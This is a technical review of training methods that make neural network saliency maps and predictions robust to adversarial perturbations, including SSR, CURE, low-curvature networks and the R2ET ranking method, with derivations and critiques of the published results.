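SSR rests on a first-order estimate. Because a small input change δ changes the gradient of a function f by about Hδ, a change of length at most r can alter the gradient by at most about r times the largest absolute eigenvalue of H:

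max ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≈ r · maxᵢ |ξᵢ|

where ξᵢ are the eigenvalues of H at x. Unlike the path-length inequality, the estimate relies on the Hessian at a single point, so it guarantees nothing for larger steps.

The training objective is ℒ + κ·s·ξmax, where ℒ is the ordinary training loss and ξmax is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The number κ sets the strength of the penalty, and s brings the eigenvalue to roughly the same scale as the loss.

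### A closed form for ReLU networks

Dombrowski and colleagues had to replace ReLU with softplus to make the Hessian of a class score usable as a penalty. Wang and colleagues keep ReLU and use the Hessian of the training loss instead. They take the formula from *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, in which Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) asked whether second-order terms improve saliency maps.

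Within one linear region, the class scores are Wᵀx + b. Column i of W is the gradient of class i's score, in other words the saliency map for class i. The softmax function turns the scores sᵢ into probabilities pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ), and the cross-entropy loss is −log of the correct class's probability. Its gradient with respect to the input is W(p − y), where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Differentiating again changes only p, because W is constant within the region. The derivative of p with respect to the scores is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Hessian of the loss is therefore

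H̃ = W (diag(p) − ppᵀ) Wᵀ

This matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so its largest eigenvalue is also its largest absolute eigenvalue.

For a CIFAR-10 image, H̃ has 3,072 rows and columns, but its largest eigenvalue can be found without building the matrix. Writing diag(p) − ppᵀ as MMᵀ and WM as B gives H̃ = BBᵀ, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues as BᵀB. That matrix has one row and column per class, so ten of each for CIFAR-10. Most of the computation goes into W, which takes one backward pass per class. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, Singla and colleagues needed about 4.2 seconds per image for a ResNet-50 on one graphics card. At that speed, one pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.3 million training images would take about two months. Wang and colleagues tested SSR only on CIFAR-10.

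### The two-class case

With two classes of probability p and 1 − p, the formula reduces to

H̃ = p(1 − p) (w1 − w2)(w1 − w2)ᵀ

where w1 and w2 are the gradients of the two scores. The matrix has a single nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖w1 − w2‖². Some values:

| Length of w1 − w2 | Probability p | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.9999 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.1 |

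Between the first two rows, the gradients stay the same length, but the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 25 because the network is more confident. The last two rows are for the second row's network with both class scores doubled or halved. Doubling the scores makes the gradients twice as long, but the eigenvalue falls by a factor of 24 because the confidence rises. Halving the scores more than doubles the eigenvalue. Neither change alters the normalized map of a class score or makes it harder to manipulate.

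So training can reduce this penalty by shortening w1 − w2 or by raising the confidence. Shorter gradients lower the penalty at uncertain images (p near 0.5), but at confident images a larger scale may lower it more.

The direction of the curvature matters too. In the two-class case, the gradient of the loss and the eigenvector are both multiples of w1 − w2. Moving along the eigenvector within a linear region therefore changes the gradient's length but not its direction, so a normalized map stays the same. Singla and colleagues prove that nearly the same holds for many classes when the predicted class has a probability near one. When several classes are plausible, the softmax can also turn the gradient of the loss or of a probability, because the mixture of the columns of W changes. The softmax never affects the map of a raw class score.

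### The missing kinks

The formula treats W as constant, but W jumps at the kinks, where a ReLU network's saliency map changes. Singla and colleagues leave the kinks out because they have zero volume. Leaving them out is harmless when describing the loss at one image, but not when analyzing an attacker who crosses kinks to reach another image.

The formula can greatly underestimate how much the gradient changes, as the two-unit network from the first section shows. Let its output be the score of one class, and fix the score of the other class at zero. At the input (0.005, −0.015), the class probability is about 0.5 and the gradient has length 1, so the eigenvalue is 0.25. By the first-order estimate, a move of length 0.03 changes the gradient of the loss by at most 0.0075. But moving to (0.005, 0.015) changes it by 0.70 and turns the map by 90 degrees.

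H̃ is more informative about the predictions than about the map. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue of Fisher Information* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) starts from the Fisher information matrix G, which describes how fast the class probabilities change with the input. For a small input change η, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities before and after the change is about ½ηᵀGη. G is the average of (∇log pᵢ)(∇log pᵢ)ᵀ over the classes, weighted by their probabilities. In a ReLU network, ∇log pᵢ is column i of W minus the probability-weighted average of all columns, so G equals W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ, which is H̃, the matrix that SSR penalizes.

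SSR therefore penalizes how easily a small input change can shift the predicted probabilities. Shen and colleagues had wanted to penalize the same eigenvalue to protect predictions, but considered it too hard to compute. They instead penalized the sum of 1/pᵢ over all classes. This sum is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so penalizing it discourages confidence, whereas the eigenvalue that SSR penalizes approaches zero as the network becomes certain.

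### The CIFAR-10 experiment

Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 with SSR and two other methods and compared them with the naturally trained ResNet-20 from their noise-averaging experiments. They ran the same top-k and targeted attacks on 500 images, as before.

The other two methods were adversarial training, which trains a network on images that an attacker has altered to cause wrong predictions, and IG-NORM, a penalty designed to stabilize Integrated Gradients. For each training image, IG-NORM takes seven steps to search for the perturbation that makes the penalty largest.

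Converted to averages as before, the supplement's results for the Gradient×Input map are:

| Attack | Training | Top-k score | Rank correlation | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Natural | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Top-k | SSR | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| Top-k | Adversarial | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
| Top-k | IG-NORM | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Targeted | Natural | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Targeted | SSR | 0.27 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
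| Targeted | Adversarial | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Targeted | IG-NORM | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

SSR improves on natural training by every measure in the table, but after a top-k attack, the pixels that originally ranked highest still have only 23% of the map's total score. SSR also improved other maps, reducing the cosine distance under the same attack from 0.20 to 0.12 for Integrated Gradients and from 0.21 to 0.12 for SmoothGrad.

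Wang and colleagues acknowledge that IG-NORM gave by far the most stable maps, but they object that it trains slowly and lowers accuracy. One pass through the training data took 0.44 hours with IG-NORM, 0.24 with adversarial training and 0.18 with SSR. The IG-NORM network classified only 49.5% of the training images correctly, compared with 82.9% for adversarial training and 81.2% for SSR. Accuracy that low makes the network of little use, however stable its maps are. IG-NORM was also sensitive to the random starting weights, so the figures come from the best of several attempts.

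Wang and colleagues claim that SSR works without a significant loss of accuracy. Their figures can't support this, because they report accuracy only on training images and give none for the naturally trained network. The 81.2% accuracy on training images is also modest, since many of the smaller networks of Dombrowski and colleagues exceeded 88% on test images.

### A weak adversarial baseline

SSR's narrow lead over adversarial training in cosine distance means little. Wang and colleagues trained the adversarial baseline on perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.25, and they state that the comparison uses pixel values from 0 to 255. On that scale, shifting all 3,072 values of an image by 2, the weakest limit in the evaluation, changes it by a Euclidean distance of 111. The baseline was therefore trained on perturbations more than 400 times smaller than those used to evaluate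 it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the supplement that adversarial training gives much more stable maps when pixel values run from 0 to 1, where a length of 0.25 is a substantial perturbation.

This also casts doubt on SSR's gain over natural training. Perturbations of length 0.25 on the larger scale are close to no perturbation, yet the network trained on them had a cosine distance of 0.16 under the targeted attack, compared with 0.24 for natural training and 0.14 for SSR. Differences in training settings or chance could explain much of the gap between that network and natural training, and SSR's gain is only slightly larger. Wang and colleagues trained 11 networks with SSR to gauge the variation between runs, but compared them with a single result for each of the other methods.

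They also test much stronger adversarial training in their supplement, using a public ResNet-50 for ImageNet trained against changes of up to 8 out of 255 per pixel value. Under the top-k attack, its Gradient×Input map had a top-k score of 0.74 and a cosine distance of 0.10, compared with 0.24 and 0.31 for the ordinary ResNet-50. This gain is far larger than SSR's, although the two experiments used different images and networks.

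### Whether the gains come from the curvature

All three measures in the table ignore the overall size of the map, so they would show no improvement if SSR only rescaled the gradients. The SSR network must therefore differ from the natural one in some other way. Making predictions less sensitive around every training image may lead to a simpler network, with smaller jumps in the map at its kinks. Or the SSR network may have fitted its training data less closely. Either effect would be indirect, because the penalty doesn't include the jumps themselves.

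The results for stronger penalties fit this reading. As κ rose from 0.3 to 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, accuracy on the training images fell from 81% to 78%, 70% and 62% after 25 passes through the data. But a larger κ didn't reliably make the maps more stable, for example by the top-k score. If the penalized eigenvalue were what limits an attacker, a stronger penalty should have helped. A more direct test would be to train another network with a penalty on gradient length alone, match its accuracy to the SSR network's, and compare their maps under the same attacks.

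Replications also need to choose the scale factor s carefully. Wang and colleagues used s = 10⁶ for pixel values from 0 to 255 and recommend s = 1 for values from 0 to 1. Rescaling the pixels from 0–255 to 0–1 multiplies the eigenvalue by 255², or about 65,000, so s = 10⁶ on the original scale penalizes the same network about 15 times as strongly as s = 1 on the smaller one.

### CURE: a finite step across the kinks

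Two years earlier, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) had used a curvature penalty to protect predictions in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*. They noticed that adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. On an ordinary ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, an attack that takes one gradient step left 38% of predictions correct, and one with 20 steps left 0.2%. After further training on attacked images, the one-step attack left 61.0% correct and the 20-step attack left 56.9%. The extra steps now hardly strengthened the attack, as expected if the loss is nearly linear around each image.

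A second-order approximation for two classes shows why curvature matters. Let c be the amount by which the loss must rise to flip the prediction, ‖g‖ the length of its gradient and ν the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian. The smallest perturbation that flips the prediction then has a length of at least

(‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

With ‖g‖ = c = 1, this limit is close to 1 for very small ν, 0.5 for ν = 4 and 0.33 for ν = 12.

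To test whether low curvature is what makes adversarially trained networks robust, the team imposed it directly. Their method, Curvature Regularization (CURE), adds a multiple of this penalty to the loss ℓ:

‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

Here z is a unit vector built from the signs of the loss gradient, and h is the step length, which they set to 1.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. They derived the penalty from the squared Frobenius norm, which Dombrowski and colleagues later penalized, but replaced the random vector with z because a few directions hold most of the curvature and the gradient tends to point along them. On CIFAR-10, the cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector averaged 0.43 before adversarial training and 0.90 after, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

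In a ReLU network with a vanishingly small h, CURE would measure H̃z, the same softmax curvature that SSR penalizes. CURE instead uses a finite step to capture changes over a larger neighborhood. This step can cross kinks, which adds the change in W to the penalty. In the two-unit example, a CURE step of length 0.03 from (0.005, −0.015) switches off the only active unit, and the length of the loss gradient drops from 0.50 to zero. Under the closed form, the gradient could change by at most 0.0075 over the same distance.

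CURE fine-tunes an already trained network for 20 passes through the data and computes its penalty with two backward passes. Strong adversarial training needs about ten backward passes to construct each attack. The results under attacks on the prediction were:

| Images | Network | Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Normal | 94.9% | 0.0% |
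| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | Normal | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-18 | Normal | 96.3% | 0.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-18 | CURE | 91.1% | 28.4% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 93% | 33% |

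Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also checked whether CURE merely hid the gradient from the attacker. An attack that doesn't use gradients did no better than the original attack, leaving the WideResNet with an accuracy of 44.5%. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) later tested two of the team's CIFAR-10 networks with a stronger targeted attack, and they still had accuracies of 38.5% and 33.7%. CURE lowered accuracy on unperturbed CIFAR-10 images by 11 to 14 percentage points.

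The CURE experiments measured predictions, not saliency maps. The penalty also controls the gradient along only one direction per image, although the estimated Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian fell during training. In later tests of gradient stability, *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) uses CURE as a baseline, and *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* borrows its finite difference. The latter also tested SSR, but only on tabular data, where SSR beat plain training on one of three datasets.

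## Networks built to have low curvature

SSR and CURE penalize the size of the curvature, and only at the training images. In *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022), Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues instead measure curvature relative to the gradient and build the network from layers that limit this relative curvature for every input.

### Why a small Hessian norm can mislead

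Joo and colleagues objected that the Hessian norm can shrink merely because the gradient does, without the function becoming any closer to linear. This matters when comparing networks because those that resist attacks on their predictions tend to have small gradients, and therefore small Hessians.

Two CIFAR-10 networks from the grid that Dombrowski and colleagues trained show how little the Hessian norm may reveal. Both use softplus with β = 10:

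| Weight decay λ | Hessian penalty ζ | Hessian norm | PCC under random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | none | 9.5 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 10⁻⁵ | 8.5 | 0.84 |

The Hessian norms are nearly equal, but the second network has much more stable saliency maps. The conjecture from the section on retraining, that strong weight decay shortens the gradients, could explain this too.

By a rough calculation, this would require the first network's gradients to be about 40% shorter. If noise adds a random change r times as long as the map and uncorrelated with it, the PCC is 1/√(1 + r²), so the two PCCs correspond to r = 1.20 and r = 0.65. The 40% follows because r is, to first order, proportional to the Hessian norm divided by the gradient norm.

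### Normalized curvature

Srinivas and colleagues define the normalized curvature of a function f at an input x as

C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε)

Here ‖H‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying f by a constant leaves C practically unchanged. C has units of one over distance, so at C = 100, a step of length 0.01 in the worst direction changes the gradient by about the gradient's own length.

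The definition leads to a version of the path-length inequality for relative changes. Suppose that C never exceeds δ near x. The logarithm of the gradient's length then changes by at most δ per unit of distance, so over a distance r the gradient can grow by at most a factor of e^(δr). The Hessian along the way is at most δ times the gradient there, which gives

‖∇f(x′) − ∇f(x)‖ / ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ δr · e^(δr)

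For small δr, the right side is close to δr. The exponential factor allows for growth in the gradient's length, which isn't visible in a normalized map. The gradient's direction can turn by at most δr radians.

Normalized curvature C (with ε = 0) is also an upper bound on the principal curvatures in the theorem on β-smoothing, because those are the eigenvalues of H/‖∇f‖ restricted to directions along a surface of equal output.

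### A bound from layer to layer

Computing C during training would require second derivatives. Srinivas and colleagues instead derive an upper limit from the properties of the individual layers. The idea is easiest to see in a chain of L functions of one variable, f = f_L(… f₂(f₁(x))). Its slope f′ is the product of the layers' slopes, and differentiating the logarithm of that product gives

f″/f′ = Σᵢ (fᵢ″/fᵢ′) · f₁′ ⋯ fᵢ₋₁′

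Each layer contributes its own normalized curvature, multiplied by the slopes of the layers before it. The slopes of the later layers cancel in the division by f′. For layers with many units, the theorem is similar:

C_f ≤ Σᵢ nᵢ · Cᵢ · S₁ ⋯ Sᵢ₋₁

where nᵢ is the number of units in layer i, Cᵢ its largest normalized curvature, and Sⱼ the most by which layer j can stretch a small change in its input. The published formula also includes the factor Sᵢ, but the proof in the appendix supports only the product up to layer i − 1. The extra factor is harmless for softplus layers, whose largest slope is 1.

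This bound depends on fewer quantities than the weight-norm bound of Dombrowski and colleagues, which multiplies the norms of all layers and squares some of them, but it is still very loose. A layer with 64 channels of 32 × 32 values has 65,536 units, so at a normalized curvature of 1 it would add 65,536 times the preceding slopes to the bound. Srinivas and colleagues drop the factor nᵢ from their penalty because they want to reduce curvature rather than certify a value for it.

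### Centered softplus

Linear layers have no curvature of their own, so all of a network's curvature comes from its activations. The normalized curvature of softplus is β times one minus its slope, so it never exceeds β. Srinivas and colleagues train a separate β for each activation layer and penalize large values.

Ordinary softplus is poorly suited to this because its output grows without limit as β approaches zero. The offset also builds up in stacked units, as in the chain from the section on SmoothGrad. With an input of zero and β = 0.8, 16 units output 3.5 instead of zero. Centered softplus removes the offset:

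s₀(x) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βx)) − log(2)/β

Centered softplus maps zero to zero for every β, so a composition of any number of these functions does too. As β grows, the function approaches ReLU, and as β shrinks, it approaches the straight line x/2. The penalty can therefore push a layer to a linear function without making its output explode. Centering makes small values of β usable during training, but it doesn't lower the curvature by itself, because subtracting a constant changes neither the slope nor the second derivative.

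### Controlling the linear layers

A small β does little to reduce curvature if the weights grow to compensate, as the scaling identity for softplus in the section on retraining showed. Srinivas and colleagues prevent this with spectral normalization, which divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value (the most by which it can stretch a vector). The largest singular value of every fully connected layer is then exactly 1. For a convolution, they normalize the whole linear map that the filters produce, not just the filters.

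Batch normalization layers need separate treatment. They divide each channel by its standard deviation over the training data, so their stretching factor is one over the smallest standard deviation. Forcing this factor down to 1 made training diverge or fail to start, so the method caps it at a value γ, which training can also adjust.

The penalty added to the training loss is

λ_β Σ βᵢ + λ_γ Σ log γⱼ

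with λ_β = 10⁻⁴ and λ_γ = 10⁻⁵. It contains only parameters of the network, so it needs no second derivatives and doesn't depend on the training images. But it isn't the bound itself, because it adds terms that the theorem multiplies.

The theorem also assumes a simple chain of layers, but a ResNet-18 has skip connections that add a block's input to its output. Such a block can double the size of a change in its input even if the layers inside it never enlarge one. Therefore, only experiments can show how low the curvature becomes.

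### The CIFAR-100 results

The main experiments use ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. The standard network has softplus with β = 1,000, which imitates ReLU but has a Hessian everywhere. The gradient penalty punishes the length of the loss gradient. LCNN stands for low-curvature neural network, the full construction described above. All networks trained for 200 passes with a weight decay of 0.0005, and the figures are averages over two runs:

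| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalized curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19.7 | 6,062 | 271 | 77.4% | 100 |
| Softplus and weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70 | 77.4% | 100 |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 70 | 77.3% | 160 |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89 | 77.2% | 270 |
| LCNN and gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25 | 77.3% | 350 |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116 | 76.5% | 500 |
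| Adversarial | 8.0 | 501 | 64 | 77.0% | 500 |

CURE and the gradient penalty produce networks with a lower Hessian norm than the LCNN, but the LCNN has lower normalized curvature because their gradients are less than half as long as its gradients. The LCNN reduces normalized curvature to about a quarter of the standard network's value and loses almost no accuracy.

However, softplus with ordinary weight decay, the recipe of Dombrowski and colleagues without the Hessian penalty, does just as well and adds nothing to the training time. Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks with only one component each:

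| Component | Normalized curvature | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalization of convolutions only | 359 | 77.6% |
| Capped batch normalization only | 66 | 77.3% |
| Centered softplus only | 57 | 77.3% |
| All three | 69 | 77.3% |

Spectral normalization accounts for most of the extra training time and doesn't reduce curvature on its own. Srinivas and colleagues suspect that the batch normalization layers compensate for it. They still recommend controlling all the layers, because in another architecture the uncontrolled ones might undo the effect. That is a reasonable precaution, but a trainable, penalized β was enough for this ResNet-18.

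They repeated the measurements with VGG-11 and with SVHN, the collection of house numbers. Normalized curvature was:

| Network and images | Standard | LCNN | Gradient penalty | LCNN and gradient penalty | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100 | 86 | 41 | 48 | 24 | 27 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 78 | 25 | 40 | 15 | 24 |
| VGG-11, SVHN | 54 | 30 | 33 | 17 | 24 |

The combination has the lowest curvature in every row. The LCNN alone always improves on the standard network but never beats adversarial training here. Both LCNN variants stay within half a percentage point of the standard network's accuracy.

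### The curvature of the loss is not the curvature of the class score

All these figures describe the training loss, not the class score whose gradient is the usual saliency map. Srinivas and colleagues chose the loss because earlier work by two of them showed that gradients of class scores can be arbitrary. Adding the same function of the input to every score changes all the score gradients but none of the predicted probabilities.

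The choice brings back some of the dependence on scale that normalization was meant to remove. Take the two-class ReLU network from the section on SSR, with p now the probability of the correct class. Within one linear region, the loss gradient has length (1 − p)‖w1 − w2‖, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is p(1 − p)‖w1 − w2‖². The normalized curvature is therefore

C = p‖w1 − w2‖

Doubling both class scores roughly doubles C when the network is confident, but the saliency map of a class score is constant throughout the region both before and after. According to the appendix, the loss always has lower normalized curvature than the class scores. This network is a counterexample because its class scores have zero normalized curvature.

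A penalty on gradient length can lower the measured curvature without making the class-score map steadier. Srinivas and colleagues use a related argument to explain why the gradient penalty reduces curvature. The loss Hessian is the sum of two parts. The first has the score gradients as a factor twice, so it shrinks when they do. The second contains the network's own curvature, which the LCNN penalty targets.

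The two-class formula may also explain a finding that the paper leaves unexplained. In the standard network, gradient and Hessian norms were more than ten times as large on test images as on training images, while normalized curvature differed by only 2.5%. Networks are usually almost certain about their training images, so 1 − p is tiny. This factor appears in both the gradient and the Hessian and cancels in C. A small loss Hessian at the training images is therefore poor evidence of low curvature elsewhere.

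### Stability of the gradients

To test the maps, Srinivas and colleagues added random noise with a length between 0.001 and 0.1 to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and measured the relative change in the loss gradient. The gradients of the LCNN with a gradient penalty were about ten times more stable than the standard network's. The measured changes closely followed the overall trend of the estimate δr, and the ratio of the networks' curvatures, 271 to 25, predicts about the same improvement.

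This test uses very weak random noise. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, its strongest noise vector is about 14 times shorter than the 2.5% noise in Dombrowski and colleagues' grid. The measure also includes changes in the gradient's length, which normalizing the map removes.

The paper doesn't include an attack on the saliency map, although that would have been a harder test. The theory doesn't rule out a successful attack either. Even if the normalized curvature never exceeded 25, the gradient could reverse direction over a distance of about 0.13 (π/25). A CIFAR-10 image moves more than three times that far when every value shifts by 2/255.

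### Attacks on the predictions

Srinivas and colleagues did attack the predictions. With changes of length 0.1 to the CIFAR-100 images, ResNet-18 kept the following accuracy:

| Training | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Standard | 37.6% |
| Softplus and weight decay | 38.0% |
| LCNN | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 61.1% |
| CURE | 61.3% |
| LCNN and gradient penalty | 63.4% |
| Adversarial | 64.7% |

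Lower curvature alone hardly protects the predictions. To first order, an input change of length r raises the loss by at most r times the gradient's length, and the LCNN's gradients are as long as the standard network's. Once a penalty has shortened the gradients, low curvature adds another two points, and this advantage grows to almost five points for input changes of length 0.2. A stronger attack produced nearly the same ranking.

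The combination comes close to adversarial training with less computation, but the adversarial baseline was weak. It was trained only on perturbations of length 0.1, found in three steps. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this length corresponds to shifting each value by less than half a brightness level out of 255.

### GELU and SiLU

Centered softplus is rare in practice, but many current networks already have smooth activations. Myana and colleagues call them the norm in modern architectures. Two common choices are

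GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Both second derivatives are largest at x = 0. The maximum is 2/√(2π) ≈ 0.80 for GELU and 0.5 for SiLU. Since the maximum for softplus is β/4, they bend as sharply at their sharpest point as softplus with β ≈ 3.2 and β = 2.

In the CIFAR-10 grid, softplus networks with β = 1 had clearly more stable maps than ReLU networks. Networks with GELU or SiLU should also have somewhat more stable maps than ReLU networks if these activations behave like softplus with the matching β. This extrapolation is uncertain because an activation's effect depends on the size of its inputs, and because GELU and SiLU differ in shape from softplus.

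*Expanded Gating Ranges Improve Activation Functions* (2024) points out that the slopes of GELU and SiLU can be negative or greater than 1. GELU's slope crosses zero near x = −0.75, where its second derivative isn't zero, so its normalized curvature is infinite there if ε is ignored. The layer-by-layer bound therefore gives no limit for a GELU network. The weight-norm bound still applies, with a largest slope of about 1.13 and a largest second derivative of 0.80.

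*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) provides controlled evidence that smooth activations help protect predictions. It compared adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks that differed in their activation. The ReLU network had 33% accuracy under attack, and every smooth activation, including SiLU, raised this by at least 5.7 points with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

For saliency maps, Myana and colleagues provide measurements on ImageNet networks with different activations. Besides their random-noise test, they ran an attack of 100 steps from each of three starting points, which sought to turn the Integrated Gradients map while preserving the prediction. The table sets the relative instability under this attack beside the earlier figures for random noise:

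| Network | Activation | Random noise | Map attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | ReLU | 30.3 | 117.3 |
| MobileNetV4 | ReLU and smooth blocks | 23.1 | 40.6 |
| EfficientNet | SiLU | 18.8 | 65.0 |
| EVA-02 | SiLU | 134.2 | 65.5 |
| ViT-Base | GELU | 20.6 | 52.3 |
| DeiT3 | GELU | 42.1 | 77.7 |

Under attack, the pure ReLU network has the least stable map, but MobileNetV4, which also contains ReLU, has the most stable one. The networks also differ in architecture and training, so the table can't isolate the effect of the activation. The table covers Integrated Gradients rather than plain gradient maps. The attack also wasn't optimal, since it produced less instability than random noise for EVA-02, possibly because it maximized the change in the map's direction rather than the instability itself.

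Smooth activations also spare the attacker the usual softplus substitution during the search, which Myana and colleagues needed only for the ReLU networks.

The ResNet-50 experiment by Mehrpanah and colleagues, described in the section on retraining, is better evidence of the activation's effect because the architecture stayed the same. Smoother activations helped in that experiment, but much less on a vision transformer.

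## A comparison of the penalties under attacks on feature rankings

The curvature penalties limit how much the whole map can change, but users often see only its highest-ranked features. A bank that must explain a loan refusal might list the applicant's eight most influential attributes. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, argue that a defense should protect this ranking directly, and propose a training method to do so. An earlier version of their work, *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, compares the method with weight decay, softplus, two Hessian penalties and SSR under the same attacks.

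### Stable values and stable rankings

Suppose that a map scores three attributes of a loan applicant, and that two different perturbations change it as follows:

| Map | Savings | Income | Age | Distance from the original | PCC with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Small change | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.996 |
| Large change | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.87 |

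The small change swaps the top two features, while the large change moves the map 11 times as far without altering the ranking. A limit on the total change guarantees the order only if the limit is below 0.014, the smallest distance at which savings and income can tie. Correlation is no more reliable here, since the map with the swapped features has the higher PCC.

Chen and colleagues show the same effect for an image. One perturbed map kept only 36% of the 50 highest-scored pixels, although it was closer to the original than another map that kept 92%. The objection matters more for a short list of named attributes than for an image, where a viewer would hardly notice if two neighboring pixels with similar scores swapped ranks.

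### Ranking thickness

Number the features by their rank in the original map, and let hᵢⱼ(x) be the score of feature i minus the score of feature j. The ranking of the top k features survives as long as hᵢⱼ stays positive whenever i is in the top k and j is not. Chen and colleagues define the thickness of one such pair as its average gap on the way to a perturbed input:

Θᵢⱼ = E ∫ hᵢⱼ(x + t(x′ − x)) dt

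where t runs from 0 to 1 and the expected value covers the perturbed inputs x′, which can come from random noise or from an attack. The thickness of the whole map is the average of Θᵢⱼ over all k(n − k) pairs, where n is the number of features. It is large when the top features start well ahead of the others and stay ahead nearby. Because it is an average, though, a wide gap in one pair can hide a reversal in another.

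The Hessian determines how fast a gap can close. If Hᵢ is its i-th row, a small input change δ changes the gap by about (Hᵢ − Hⱼ)·δ. Averaged along a straight path of length ε, the gap can shrink by at most about half of ε‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖, so

Θᵢⱼ ≥ hᵢⱼ(x) − (ε/2) ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖

approximately. Low curvature therefore preserves the gap that is already there but doesn't widen it.

An exact version of this argument guarantees that the order stays the same for any input change shorter than the smallest gap divided by the largest value of ‖Hᵢ − Hⱼ‖ in the neighborhood. If that norm is 1 everywhere in the loan example, savings stays ahead of income for changes shorter than 0.02 and ahead of age for changes shorter than 0.40. To extend the 0.40 guarantee to savings and income, a Hessian penalty would have to reduce the curvature by a factor of 20. The ratio of gap to norm, like normalized curvature, stays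 the same when the network's output is multiplied by a constant.

### The training term

The ratio proved unstable as a training target, so Chen and colleagues use two separate terms in a method they call R2ET. With ℒ as the ordinary loss, the objective is

ℒ − λ₁ Σ hᵢⱼ(x) + λ₂ ‖H(x)‖

where the sum runs over the same pairs as before. Setting λ₁ to zero leaves a plain Hessian penalty, and setting λ₂ to zero leaves only the reward for wide gaps. A variant compares only the pairs most likely to swap, which consist of the lowest-ranked top features and the highest-ranked of the rest. Each training example needs two extra backward passes, while the adversarial training that the paper cites for comparison searches for 40 steps.

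Splitting the ratio reintroduces a dependence on scale. The maps in this work are gradients of a class probability p, so for a ReLU network with one score and a sigmoid output, every gap contains the factor p(1 − p), as SSR's penalty does in the two-class case. Training can therefore widen the gaps by making the network less confident, without making any ranking safer.

One of the paper's theorems also gives weaker support than Chen and colleagues suggest for their claim that wide gaps make attacks harder. It shows that an attack algorithm finishes within a number of steps that grows with the range of the gaps. But this is only the most steps the attacker could need, so an attack may still finish quickly when the gaps are wide. The guarantee based on the smallest gap supports their claim better.

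### Networks, data and attacks

*Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* uses seven datasets. Three are tables of data about people (Adult, Bank and COMPAS), converted to 28, 18 and 16 binary inputs respectively and used with neural networks that have one hidden layer. CIFAR-10 is used with a ResNet-18. The other three are pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST and two collections of brain networks, ADHD and BP. For these, the model compares the internal representations of two inputs to predict whether they belong to the same class.

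The ranking attack directly targets each trained network and lowers the sum of the gaps between the top k features and all others. A second attack maximizes the squared distance between the saliency maps. On tabular data, the attacker could move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 1, enough to switch one binary attribute. The limit for CIFAR-10 was 5. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, as the paper's noise settings suggest, that is less than a tenth of a brightness level per value on average.

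On ADHD, the distance attack left 81% of the plain network's top 50 features in place, but the ranking attack left 46%. A defender who tests only against changes in value may therefore overestimate how stable the ranking is.

### Top-k overlap for each defense

This table gives the top-k overlap in percent after the ranking attack. It uses k = 8 for the three tables and k = 50 for the rest, although the paper's appendix gives k = 100 for CIFAR-10:

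| Training | Adult | Bank | COMPAS | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ADHD | BP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
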